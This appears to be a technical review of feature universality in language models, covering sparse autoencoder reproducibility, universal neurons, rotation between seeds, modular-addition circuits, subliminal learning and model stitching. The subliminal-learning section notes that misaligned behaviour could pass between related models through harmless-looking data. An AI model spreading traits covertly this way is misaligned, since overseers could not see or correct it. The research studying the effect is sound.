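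Leask and colleagues tested whether real latents are such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a large SAE with 49,152 latents. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. A language model given explanations of the parts picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts resembled latents of a smaller SAE trained directly on GPT-2. However, the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder vectors.

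If one model's dictionary has an "Einstein" latent and another's has only "scientist", "German" and "famous person" latents, a one-to-one comparison would list Einstein as unshared. This could happen just because of the width of the dictionaries, or because the same width suits one model better than the other.

The right threshold also varies between dictionaries. Leask and colleagues found that a cosine similarity of 0.7 separated new latents from redundant ones in their GPT-2 dictionaries, but that the boundary was near 0.4 for two public dictionaries of Gemma 2 2B. Using 0.7 for the Gemma dictionaries would class many latents as missing from the smaller one even though it already represents their content.

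### A model that has learned nothing

A latent can be interpretable without corresponding to anything the model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, these SAEs had explanation and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs trained on the trained models. A random network still passes on information about its input, so an SAE can find latents that respond to particular words even if the model never learned to use those latents.

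Reproducibility differs between trained and randomly initialised models. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply and unstable latents dominated over a wide range of cosine thresholds, although explanation scores could still be high.

This changes how one should read Paulo and Belrose's interpretable orphans. A good explanation shows that a latent responds to something a person can name, but not that the model uses that property. A second dictionary that lacks the latent may therefore not have missed anything important.

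### Making dictionaries more reproducible

The most successful remedy Gerasimov and colleagues tried was to pool several dictionaries. They collected the latents of independently seeded SAEs, dropped near-duplicates and ranked the rest by how often they reappeared. They then built a new dictionary from the top 16,384 and trained it briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. On standard tests, it was slightly better at isolating known concepts in single latents but slightly worse on two tests of removing concepts. During training, some latents moved towards less reproducible directions, which suggests those directions are useful for reconstruction.

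Pooling requires several training runs, and it may also cause a comparison between models to miss real differences. If only one of the models has a rare feature that SAEs find only occasionally, that feature would rank low in the pool and drop out.

Other methods constrain a single run. Archetypal SAEs tie each direction to typical points in the training data. Their inventors tested them on vision models, and Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from them on text. Changing the loss to give low-variance directions more weight reduced the number of unstable latents, but the resulting SAEs explained much less variance. Mutual feature regularization instead trains several SAEs together and pushes them to agree. Song and colleagues object that this reduces the disagreement without addressing its cause. It would also make agreement between seeds useless as a check,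 since the training enforces it.

Another option, which takes less compute, is to keep the ordinary dictionary and flag its unreliable parts. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* does this with six statistics computed from a single run. They rank a stable latent above an unstable one about 87% of the time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, recommends reporting stability across seeds alongside reconstruction loss.

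### What a missing match can mean

If a latent in one model's dictionary has no counterpart in another model's, the second model may lack the feature, but the missing match alone does not show this. The second model's SAE may have missed the feature with this seed, covered the same region with other directions, or represented it through several broader latents. A matching latent may also exist but fall just below the threshold. All of this happens even between dictionaries of a single model, where the underlying features are the same by construction.

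To get stronger evidence, one can retrain both models' SAEs with several seeds and check whether the latent keeps appearing in one model and never appears in the other. One can also look for the information instead of the latent, as Leask and colleagues did with "make sure", by checking whether the second dictionary reconstructs activations worse where the latent is active. When the dictionaries come from different models, this test can only show a gap in the second dictionary, so one would also have to check the second model's raw activations.

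Features can also be compared by their effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), which studies the vision model DINOv2, proposes reporting how many matched pairs of features have the same effect on the output when removed, alongside how many have similar decoder vectors. The share of pairs with the same effect rose between layers 6 and 11, so this kind of agreement can also depend on depth.

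## Features in models that differ only in training seed

Two language models that differ only in training seed allow the cleanest comparison. They have the same architecture and training data, so neither architecture nor data can explain a feature that only one model has. The SAE-seed instability described above still affects comparisons of their latents. Comparing neurons avoids this problem because researchers can measure neurons without training an SAE.

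### Single neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley et al., 2024) compared the MLP neurons of GPT-2 models trained from five different seeds. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' coordinate system would change what the model computes. It therefore makes sense to ask whether a neuron in one model has a counterpart in another, whereas a single coordinate of the residual stream has no such fixed role.

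Gurnee and colleagues ran the models on 100 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in each of the other four. As a baseline, they repeated the search after replacing the neurons of each layer with random mixtures of those neurons. The score of neuron $i$, its excess correlation, is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}\right),$$

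where $M$ is the set of other models, $\rho_{ij}^m$ is the correlation with neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho_{ij}^{\,m}$ is the correlation with the $j$-th random mixture. They called a neuron universal if its score was above 0.5. Only 1.23% of neurons passed in GPT-2 medium, 1.26% in Pythia 160M and 4.16% in GPT-2 small. A neuron with a close match in one model usually had one in the others too. For universal neurons, the best correlation differed by only about 0.1 on average between the most and the least similar model.

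Most universal neurons were easy to interpret. One responds to medical text, another responds when the previous token is a comma, and another makes years between 1700 and 2050 less likely as the next token. They are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of neurons with a single meaning. The inputs to the other neurons follow something close to a bell curve, which is typical of a sum of many unrelated signals. If most features are in superposition, two models can have the same features but spread them over their neurons differently, so the low percentages don't show that the models share few features.

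*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training. By the same cut-off, 4.74% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through training and 5.71% were three quarters of the way through. More than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at a later one, and in the last two layers more than 90% were. The choice of cut-off affects the percentage far more than the stage of training does. At the last checkpoint, 11.33% of neurons passed at a cut-off of 0.4 and 2.41% at 0.6.

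Nandan and colleagues also set the outputs of universal neurons to zero and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The change was substantial, especially for first-layer neurons, while zeroing non-universal neurons had little effect. It is unclear how many non-universal neurons they zeroed. In the results section, they describe zeroing all of them, but that would be about 95% of the MLP neurons, and GPT-2 could hardly keep working without them. In the methods section, they call them control neurons, which suggests a smaller sample, but they don't give its size. If that sample was smaller than the universal group, the comparison doesn't show that universal neurons matter more individually.

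### Latents that recur across seeds

The earliest evidence about latents comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained two one-layer transformers on the same data with different seeds and matched the models' latents by the correlation of their activations. Each model's latents resembled the other model's latents more than they resembled their own model's neurons, as one would expect if superposition hides shared features when neurons are compared.

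Bricken and colleagues called similarity between models that differ only in seed the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. To argue for broader universality, they pointed to similar features in other models. Earlier one-layer models with a different activation function had neurons for base64, hexadecimal and text in capitals, and another researcher's dictionary for a six-layer model had latents for German and for title case. Matching features by their descriptions is weaker evidence than correlating their activations, because two latents that both "respond to German" may be active on different tokens. Bricken and colleagues found nothing clearly analogous to the emotion neurons that others had reported in a model trained on images and text.

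Models trained from different seeds can also divide up their work in similar ways. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied four seeds of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and no MLPs. They slightly perturbed the weights of each attention head and measured how changes in the model's overall loss covaried with changes in its loss on a particular token. This gave each token a list of 16 numbers, one per head, which they plotted in two dimensions. Tokens of the same kind, such as the starts of words, numbers or repeated phrases, landed in the same regions of the plot for all four seeds. However, the plots resemble each other partly in their overall shape. In the seed they examined most closely, a single direction accounted for 95% of the variance at the end of training, so any similar model would give a long, thin plot.

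### Rotating one model onto another

Matching activations shows that latents in two models respond to the same text. A harder test is whether an SAE trained on one model works on the other. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, ran this test on nine versions of Pythia 70M, a six-layer model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. An SAE mostly failed when applied unchanged to another seed's activations. Its explained variance, averaged over pairs of seeds, ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 depending on the location in the model, and was negative from the output of the third layer onwards. A negative value means the reconstruction is worse than always guessing the average activation vector.

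McCann corrected for the difference between the models' coordinate systems with a Procrustes fit, which finds the rotation that brings one set of points as close as possible to another. Let $A_0$ and $A_N$ hold the two models' activations on the same text, with one row per token and the average subtracted. The fit chooses

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert A_N O - A_0 \rVert_F^2.$$

The double bars with subscript $F$ stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The condition $O^\top O = I$ restricts $O$ to orthogonal matrices, which can rotate or reflect the points but not stretch them. Expanding the square gives

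$$\lVert A_N \rVert_F^2 + \lVert A_0 \rVert_F^2 - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(O^\top A_N^\top A_0).$$

Only the last term depends on $O$, so the task is to maximize that trace. The singular value decomposition of $A_N^\top A_0$ is $U \Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ is diagonal with no negative entries. The best choice is then $R = UV^\top$, which requires no iterative training. The fit is also more constrained than an ordinary linear stitch, because an orthogonal matrix of this size has 130,816 free parameters and a general one has 262,144.

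After this one rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance in the other seeds' activations. A similar drift occurs within a single training run. An SAE transferred between an early checkpoint and the final checkpoint of one seed had an explained variance at layer 3 of −0.86 before rotation and 0.73 after. McCann describes that result as a single data point.

McCann concludes that SAE dictionaries are universal up to rotation, but explained variance is weak evidence for this. In a much smaller model from the same study, McCann gave the SAE Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and the SAE still explained 94% to 98% of the variance. An SAE can therefore explain most of the variance in vectors that contain no features, provided they vary along the same directions and by the same amounts as real activations, and those are the directions that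 a Procrustes fit aligns.

For a more telling measure, McCann ran the first seed's SAE on both models and correlated each latent's activations to see whether it was active on the same tokens. In Pythia, the average correlation was close to zero before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Between 15% and 51% of latents, depending on the location, reached a correlation above 0.5. Rotation recovers a good deal of common structure, but many latents still behave quite differently on the second model.

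The same caution applies to steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. McCann built three in one Pythia seed, for sentiment, names and the size of numbers, and added them unchanged to other seeds. They shifted the output probabilities 1.8 to 10 times as much as in the original model. McCann calls this "inverted" transfer, but KL divergence, the measure used, is never negative, so the result shows only that the vectors disturbed the other models more, not that their effect reversed. Rotating the vectors first might improve the transfer, but McCann lists this as a prediction still to test in *Features of SAEs are universal*, a plainer account of the same work.

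McCann also claims that $R$ is a uniformly random rotation. Its average distance from the identity matrix is 31.99, against an expected 32.00 for random rotations, and its eigenvalues are spread evenly around a circle. But for any orthogonal matrix

$$\lVert R - I \rVert_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

so the distance only shows that the trace of $R$ is close to zero. A matrix that moves every coordinate along by one place also has a trace of zero and evenly spread eigenvalues, and nothing about it is random. McCann did check that $R$ isn't close to a mere reordering of coordinates. The same shift carried out in some other coordinate system would probably pass that check as well. What the tests do establish is that the models' coordinate systems are very far from aligned.

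### Decoder cosines near 0.9

This makes another of McCann's results puzzling. McCann trained a separate SAE on each Pythia seed and compared their decoder vectors without rotating them. The average cosine similarity between a latent and its best match was 0.91 to 0.93. McCann's explanation is that the decoders of the two SAEs line up and only the encoders read from a rotated frame.

If each decoder describes its own model's features, even a shared feature should have unrelated directions in two models trained from different seeds, before one model's space is rotated to align with the other's. With 4,096 latents in 512 dimensions, the latent that best matches an unrelated direction has a cosine of about 0.16 with it.

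The most likely explanation is that the SAEs started from the same initial values and changed little during training. If two SAEs start with the same random decoder, every latent in one has a counterpart in the other with a cosine of exactly 1 before training. McCann trained the Pythia SAEs on 65,536 tokens (256 sequences of 256). Ghosh and colleagues used 76 times as many in their smallest run, and only 2% of the resulting SAE's latents closely matched those of a fully trained SAE. McCann doesn't state whether the SAEs shared their initial values, but retraining them with different SAE seeds would settle the question. If this explanation is correct, the cosines should drop to around 0.16.

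Two SAEs trained on the same model often match far less closely than McCann's did across models. In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, SAEs that differed only in seed and had the same relative width as McCann's matched on 1.1% to 3.9% of latents at a cosine of 0.7. Those were TopK SAEs compared under a stricter matching rule. McCann's ReLU design tends to be more reproducible, but no SAE design can make features match across models with unrelated coordinate systems.

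McCann presents the decoder cosine as the standard evidence for universality and criticises earlier work for relying on it. The criticism doesn't apply to the results of Bricken and colleagues or Lan and colleagues, whose comparisons did not depend on a shared coordinate system.

### The same function by different circuits

Two models with perfectly matching features might still compute their answers in different ways. On small tasks, researchers can check this by working out the whole algorithm each model uses.

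One such task is modular addition, finding the remainder of $a + b$ after division by $n$. The general method that Chughtai and colleagues found, turning group elements into matrices and multiplying them, is easy to picture here. The matrix for $a$ is a rotation by the angle $2\pi k a/n$, where the whole number $k$ is called the frequency. Multiplying two rotations adds their angles. The network then scores each possible answer $c$ by

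$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a + b - c)}{n}\right),$$

which is largest when $c$ is correct. For $n = 113$ there are 56 distinct frequencies, and any of them works. Networks add up the scores from several, which widens the gap between the right answer and its closest rivals, and which ones they use varies with the seed.

The correlation between waves of different frequencies, computed over all values of $a$, is exactly zero. Two networks that learned different frequencies would therefore share no features when features are matched by activation pattern, even though both networks solve the task equally well and by the same method.

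Networks can also differ in the method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, described two for modular addition. Both place $a$ and $b$ on a circle. The clock method multiplies their coordinates to add the angles, as above. The pizza method averages the two points instead, which gives a point halfway between them, and works out the sum from the direction of that point. Its score is

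$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{\pi k\,(a-b)}{n}\right)\right| \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{n}\right).$$

The extra factor is close to zero when $a$ and $b$ lie on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre and has no clear direction. The network needs other frequencies to cover those cases. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in settings or starting weights could lead networks to learn different methods, and that some networks ran several in parallel. But the clearest contrast was between networks with and without ordinary attention, so the design mattered at least as much as the seed.

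McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that these solutions are versions of one algorithm. In their account, each neuron responds to numbers near evenly spaced points, which narrows down the possible answers, and neurons of different frequencies together leave only one. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, by which the remainders after division by 3, 5 and 7 identify any number below 105. On this view, networks trained from different seeds learn the same algorithm but differ in nearly everything a feature comparison would measure.

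It is harder to tell how far this applies to less tidy tasks. In McCann's smaller experiment, five two-layer transformers learned to track nested brackets of three kinds. They started from different seeds but shared fixed input and output weights, which should make them more alike. In three of four comparisons, the outputs were almost identical. But the models relied on their components to different degrees. When each of ten components was removed, the damage in one model had a correlation of only 0.52 to 0.69 with the damage in another.

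### Traits that pass between related models

In subliminal learning, shared starting weights affect whether one model picks up another's behaviour. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025, *Subliminal Learning*) fine-tuned a student model on number sequences generated by a teacher model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could spread the same way, through data that looked harmless. They found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model. Such models start fine-tuning with identical weights, so they are much more closely related than two models trained separately from different seeds.

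A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Let the student start from weights $\theta$ and the teacher have weights $\theta + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a small change that includes the preference for owls. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the training text with respect to its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$. If the student learns to copy them by reducing the squared error, one small step of size $\eta$ changes its weights by $\eta J^\top J \Delta$. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

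$$\Delta^\top\left(\eta J^\top J \Delta\right) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0.$$

To this approximation, imitation never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar theorem. This guarantee doesn't hold if the student and teacher start from different weights, because their outputs then differ for many reasons unrelated to owls. Even if they start from the same weights, it doesn't ensure that the student picks up the preference for owls, which is only one part of $\Delta$.

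*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) argues that a teacher's trait acts like a steering vector added to its activations, and that training on the teacher's output teaches the student to reproduce that vector. Some traits, such as a preference for raccoons or giraffes, did not change the model's behaviour when researchers added their vectors directly, and these traits did not pass to students either. The vectors helped predict number sequences most reliably when the vector and the sequences came from the same model. The paper concludes that transfer depends on components of the vector that are specific to one model.

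Some parts of this process are similar across models. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how training on one teacher's output changed a student's preferences for 30 traits. In 75% of 900 cases, some other trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that favoured emerald could raise the probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". The researchers repeated the experiment in five models from different developers, pairing each teacher with a student from the same checkpoint. The pattern of which groups of traits strengthened each other was fairly similar across models, with a median correlation of 0.72 for cities, 0.59 for colours and 0.46 for animals. Traits seem to be grouped in roughly the same way across models, even though a teacher's numbers transmit a trait best when the student is the same model.

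There is also some evidence of transfer between different base models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reviews this evidence and calls it decent, but notes that the effect is strongest when the models share a base. Some of this evidence comes from a related phenomenon called phantom transfer. One explanation for phantom transfer is that the training data still contain subtle hints of the trait's meaning, which a different model could pick up without sharing any weights.

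### Is subliminal learning an artefact of fine-tuning?

Most of these experiments don't train all of the student's weights. They use LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA.$$

The matrices $B$ and $A$ are narrow, so their product has rank at most $r$, and $\alpha$ sets its scale. A higher rank lets the correction take more complicated forms.

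In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning first grew stronger and then weaker as they raised the LoRA rank. A Qwen2.5-7B student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for wolves mentioned wolves in 9% of its answers at rank 4, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 8.9% for the original model. The rank that produced the strongest effect varied between animals, and the effect disappeared with full fine-tuning.

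The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. The student above had trained with Qwen's default prompt. At rank 32, it answered "wolf" 50% of the time with that prompt, 20% with a prompt that named ChatGPT instead, and 13% with no system prompt. For cats and eagles, switching on the LoRA correction only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is too fragile to transmit traits reliably.

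Later work has weakened the claim about rank. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports that Feng (2026) found that the rise and fall disappeared when each rank had its own tuned learning rate and there was enough training data. The AI agents it studied had observed the rise and fall. They also found that high-rank LoRA transferred a preference for cats better when they restricted it to the earlier half of the layers, which the paper confirmed for five animals. This fits the work of Nief and colleagues, who traced most of the effect to the MLPs in the first half of the model.

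*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports little loss at high ranks even without such restrictions. Its students, based on Qwen3-VL, learned from 100,000 number sequences, ten times as many as Nief and colleagues used. At rank 8, the log-probability of answers expressing the teacher's trait rose by 3.87 on average, a factor of about 48. At rank 256 it rose by 3.42, a factor of about 31, and all 12 students showed a gain. This measure can detect changes too small to alter the model's answers, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

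Results for full fine-tuning are more mixed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found no transfer with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, at any of eight learning rates. Plain stochastic gradient descent produced transfer, though less than LoRA. At one of the eight learning rates, AdamW worsened the model's predictions on ordinary text at least as much as gradient descent had, so the lack of transfer was not simply due to AdamW changing the model too little. The paper also cites Feng, who obtained transfer with full fine-tuning after greatly increasing the amount of data, and Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), who obtained it with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, when they gave the teacher its trait through a steering vector.

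Several groups have produced the effect without LoRA, so calling it an "artefact of LoRA" is too strong. But LoRA does make the effect much easier to obtain from the 10,000 or so examples that most of these studies use. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* plausibly attributes this to LoRA limiting how far fine-tuning can move the student from the base model. The calculation above holds only for small changes around shared weights, so a method that keeps the student close to its starting point should preserve the effect for longer.

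## Features in models of different size and architecture

Features match less well between two models that differ only in training seed than between two SAEs trained on the same model. A change of architecture or size may reduce the match further, and these seed effects are the baseline for measuring any further drop.

### A Transformer and a Mamba model

Wang and colleagues compared Pythia 160M, a Transformer, with Mamba 130M. A Transformer uses attention to access all earlier tokens. Mamba replaces attention with a fixed-size state that it updates at each token. The two models share a tokenizer and were trained on the same text collection, so architecture is the main difference between them.

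On average, Pythia latents had a correlation of 0.68 with their best match in Mamba. The correlation was above 0.7 for more than 55% of Pythia latents and above 0.95 for more than 25%. The table compares the 0.68 average with the averages for a new SAE seed and a new model seed.

| Setting | New SAE seed | New model seed | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 0.806 | 0.725 | 0.681 |
| TopK SAEs | 0.726 | 0.680 | 0.643 |
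| Correlations measured on computer code | 0.806 | 0.782 | 0.745 |
| Models with 2.8 billion parameters | 0.878 | 0.847 | 0.792 |

In the last row, the middle column compares Pythia 2.8B with an earlier version of the same model.

Most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 comes from the SAEs. In the main experiment, changing only the SAE seed lowers the average correlation to 0.81. Changing the model seed as well lowers it by another 0.08, and changing the architecture by another 0.04. Across all the settings tested, the change of architecture lowered the average by between 0.02 and 0.06. These figures slightly understate the effect of architecture because Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia. A Pythia latent therefore has about 590,000 candidate matches in Mamba but only 295,000 in another Pythia, and having more candidates raises the correlation of the best match.

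Wang and colleagues also subtracted each latent's model-seed score from its Mamba score. The absolute difference was below 0.05 for more than 60% of latents, and they take this to mean that both architectures have these features. But a latent that scores 0.3 in both comparisons also has a difference of zero, so some of these latents may have no good counterpart in either comparison.

The quality of matches also depends on the direction of matching. Mamba latents had better matches in Pythia (0.74 on average) than Pythia latents had in Mamba. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba having more layers devoted to simple features, which match more easily. They also tested RWKV, a hybrid of a Transformer and a recurrent network. RWKV latents had average best correlations of 0.49 in Pythia and 0.55 in Mamba. In the other direction, the averages were higher, at 0.61 for Pythia latents and 0.71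 for Mamba latents. RWKV may have more features of its own, or its SAEs may be less reliable. Comparing two SAEs of RWKV would help to decide between these explanations.

Percentages of shared features mean little without a random baseline. Nagaraj, Joshi and Kunder (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, matched latents from Mamba 130M with latents from Pythia 70M and classed 99.98% of Mamba's as aligned. They scored each pair by Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens on which both latents are active divided by the number on which at least one is. The best matches scored between 0.23 and 0.41, and they chose a threshold of 0.35 after seeing this range. Even in the closest pair, both latents were active on only 41% of the tokens where at least one was. They had no random baseline, and chance alone can produce such scores if latents are active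 often enough. Two unrelated latents that are each active on a fraction $p$ of tokens have a Jaccard similarity of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.38 when $p$ is 0.55.

### Simple features match best

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each latent's complexity from its strongest activations. Simpler latents tended to have better matches. Pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a word ending. A pair for the phrase "more or less" had a correlation of 0.83. In a pair with a correlation of 0.36, the Pythia latent responds to particular kinds of intellectual work, such as treatises and hymns, and the Mamba latent responds to long words connected with books, videos and events. Most latents with a correlation below about 0.2 had no clear meaning.

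A low score can therefore mean that a feature is missing or that two models represent the same abstract theme but respond most strongly to different examples of it. Wang and colleagues could not separate these cases, so they did not identify any features specific to one architecture. They warn that jointly trained dictionaries could also split a shared but abstract feature into two different ones.

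This makes it harder to find out what only one model can do, because advanced abilities seem more likely to depend on complex features than on simple ones such as comma detectors. Matches also get worse with complexity between two Pythia models trained from different seeds, so the decline isn't specific to Mamba. It is weaker between two SAEs trained on the same model, but only because the simplest latents there matched slightly worse than the next simplest. The data don't show whether complex features differ more between models or are just harder to correlate.

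### One algorithm, two circuits

The comparison of circuits covers one simple skill, induction. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, a language model tends to predict B. In a Transformer, two attention heads are mainly responsible for this prediction. One copies information about A to the position of B. When A reappears, the other finds the position that carries this information and raises the probability of B.

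Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the corresponding parts of Mamba. They ran the model on a normal text and on one with A or B replaced, then transferred activations from the altered run into the normal one along one path at a time. If the model's score for B dropped sharply, that path mattered. The largest drop came from the state at layer 17 of 24. At that layer, a convolution, which mixes each token with the few before it, combines A and B and writes them into the state. The model reads them out when A appears again.

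Both models thus store B together with the token that preceded it and look it up later, but Mamba writes the information one position late, at the token after B. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in early work on a second task and don't know what it is for. If the delay also means that Mamba's latents are sometimes active one token later than their Pythia counterparts, correlating activations token by token would miss the match.

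The evidence that the algorithm is the same is qualitative, since Wang and colleagues did not measure how similar the two circuits are. Induction is also among the simplest skills a language model has.

### The geometry of matched latents

Lan and colleagues asked whether latents that match by activation are also arranged similarly in the two models' activation spaces. They compared the decoder vectors of matched latents using SVCCA, which finds linear combinations that correlate well, and RSA, which measures how similarly the distances between latents are ranked in the two models.

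The pairing doesn't guarantee a high score. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that even within one model, latents with identical activations can have unrelated directions. For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA gave 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings of the same latents. RSA gave 0.195, compared with 0.0004. In Pythia 70M and 160M, as in Gemma, the middle layers agreed most, and the first layer showed no significant similarity to any other.

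The RSA score is low partly because most pairs of vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular. The distance between two decoder vectors of length 1 is $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so most distances are close to 1.41 and their ranking depends on tiny differences.

Lan and colleagues repeated the test on latents related to particular subjects. For 24 pairs related to emotions in Pythia 70M and 160M, the SVCCA score was 0.83, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairs. For 21 pairs related to countries in Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B, the score was 0.39, compared with 0.17 for shuffled pairs, but this difference was not statistically significant.

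They also matched Pythia 70M with a copy whose weights were random apart from the word embeddings. The scores were very low, which suggests that the shared geometry comes from what the models learned, not just from the text. But only about 1% of the pairs passed the filters, and the SAEs in this test were poor.

### How filtering affects the scores

Lan and colleagues apply the three filters described earlier before computing these scores. The filters remove punctuation latents, pairs that share no top token, and cases where several latents were matched to the same partner.

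Between two SAEs of a one-layer model, the punctuation filter raised SVCCA from 0.73 to 0.94, while filtering out seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. Requiring one-to-one pairs raised the score for one pair of Pythia layers from 0.03 to 0.35, but most other scores changed little and some fell. Requiring a common top token should also raise scores, because it removes the pairs most likely to be wrong.

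The pairs are filtered because correlation can match unrelated latents. For example, a latent that is most active on exclamation marks might really respond to the names before them, and it could be paired with one that responds to food. Only a minority of pairs, typically about 20%, remain after filtering. For layer 3 of Pythia 70M and layer 5 of Pythia 160M, 8,170 of 32,768 pairs passed the punctuation filter, and 4,796 were left once each latent could appear only once. The 0.70 for Gemma therefore means that latents with a plausible partner have a similar arrangement in both models. It doesn't measure the other latents, which may be absent from the other model, poorly captured by its SAE, or removed by a filter despite having a match. Lan and colleagues draw the same conclusion and say that the dissimilar regions don't prove a lack of universal features.

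Rare features have little chance of being matched when the sample is small. For the Gemma models, Lan and colleagues measured correlations on 22,500 tokens. A latent active on one token in 10,000 would be active only about twice in that sample, too seldom for a reliable match. Wang and colleagues used a million tokens, in which the same latent would be active about 100 times.

The quality of the SAEs also affects the scores, sometimes more than the difference between models does. Two SAEs of Pythia 70M that differed only in seed, each trained on just 100 million tokens, had an average SVCCA of 0.38 when compared at the same layer, while two Gemma models of different sizes scored 0.70. Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B are closely related but scored only 0.3 with 7% of pairs kept. Their SAEs had different designs and widths, and the comparison used a late layer, where scores tend to be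 lower.

### Running one model from another's activations

Stitching avoids the selection of latents by mapping whole activation vectors. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted stitches between small and large models of the same family. For a small model's activation $h_A$ and a large model's activation $h_B$ on the same token, they trained a map up, $T_\uparrow$, and a map down, $T_\downarrow$. Each is a matrix plus an offset. They trained both at once to minimize

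$$\lVert T_\uparrow h_A - h_B \rVert^2 + \lVert T_\downarrow h_B - h_A \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert T_\downarrow T_\uparrow h_A - h_A \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert T_\uparrow T_\downarrow h_B - h_B \rVert^2,$$

with each squared error averaged over the vector's entries. The first two terms reward accurate maps. The last two, to which they gave equal weight ($\alpha = 1$), reward maps that undo each other.

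To test a stitch, the researchers ran the first model up to a chosen layer, mapped its activations into the second model's space, and let the second model finish the computation. The table gives the resulting cross-entropy on web text. For the last column, they mapped the large model's activations into the small model's space and back before the large model continued.

| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small | Large to small and back |
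|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M, 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small, medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

In the Gemma 2 models, loss rises more when the large model continues from the small model's activations than when the small model continues from the large model's. When the 9B model continues from the 2B model's activations, its loss rises from 2.36 to 3.28, and the typical probability it gives to the correct next token falls by a factor of 2.5. When the 2B model continues from the 9B model's activations, its loss rises from 2.52 to 2.73, and that probability falls by a factor of 1.2. One possible interpretation is that the large model contains the small model's features and many more.

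The other two pairs don't fit this reading as well. A hybrid that starts with the small model is unlikely to predict much better than the small model does, so the small model's own loss is a fairer baseline than the large model's. Against that baseline, going from small to large raises the loss by 0.01 in GPT-2 and 0.39 in Pythia, while going from large to small raises it by 0.28 and 0.61, so the asymmetry reverses in both pairs. In Gemma, going from small to large is still worse, with an increase of 0.76 against 0.21. Chen and colleagues stitched the Gemma models about three quarters of the way through their layers and the other pairs at or before the middle, so depth may partly explain the difference.

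### Carrying an SAE from a narrow model to a wide one

A stitch can also carry a whole SAE from the small model to the large one. The procedure maps the large model's activation down, applies the small model's SAE and maps the reconstruction back up. Because the maps are linear apart from their offsets, the three steps combine into a single new SAE. If $P_\uparrow$ and $P_\downarrow$ are the matrices of the two maps, the new encoder and decoder directions are

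$$W_{\text{enc}}' = W_{\text{enc}} P_\downarrow, \qquad d_i' = P_\uparrow d_i.$$

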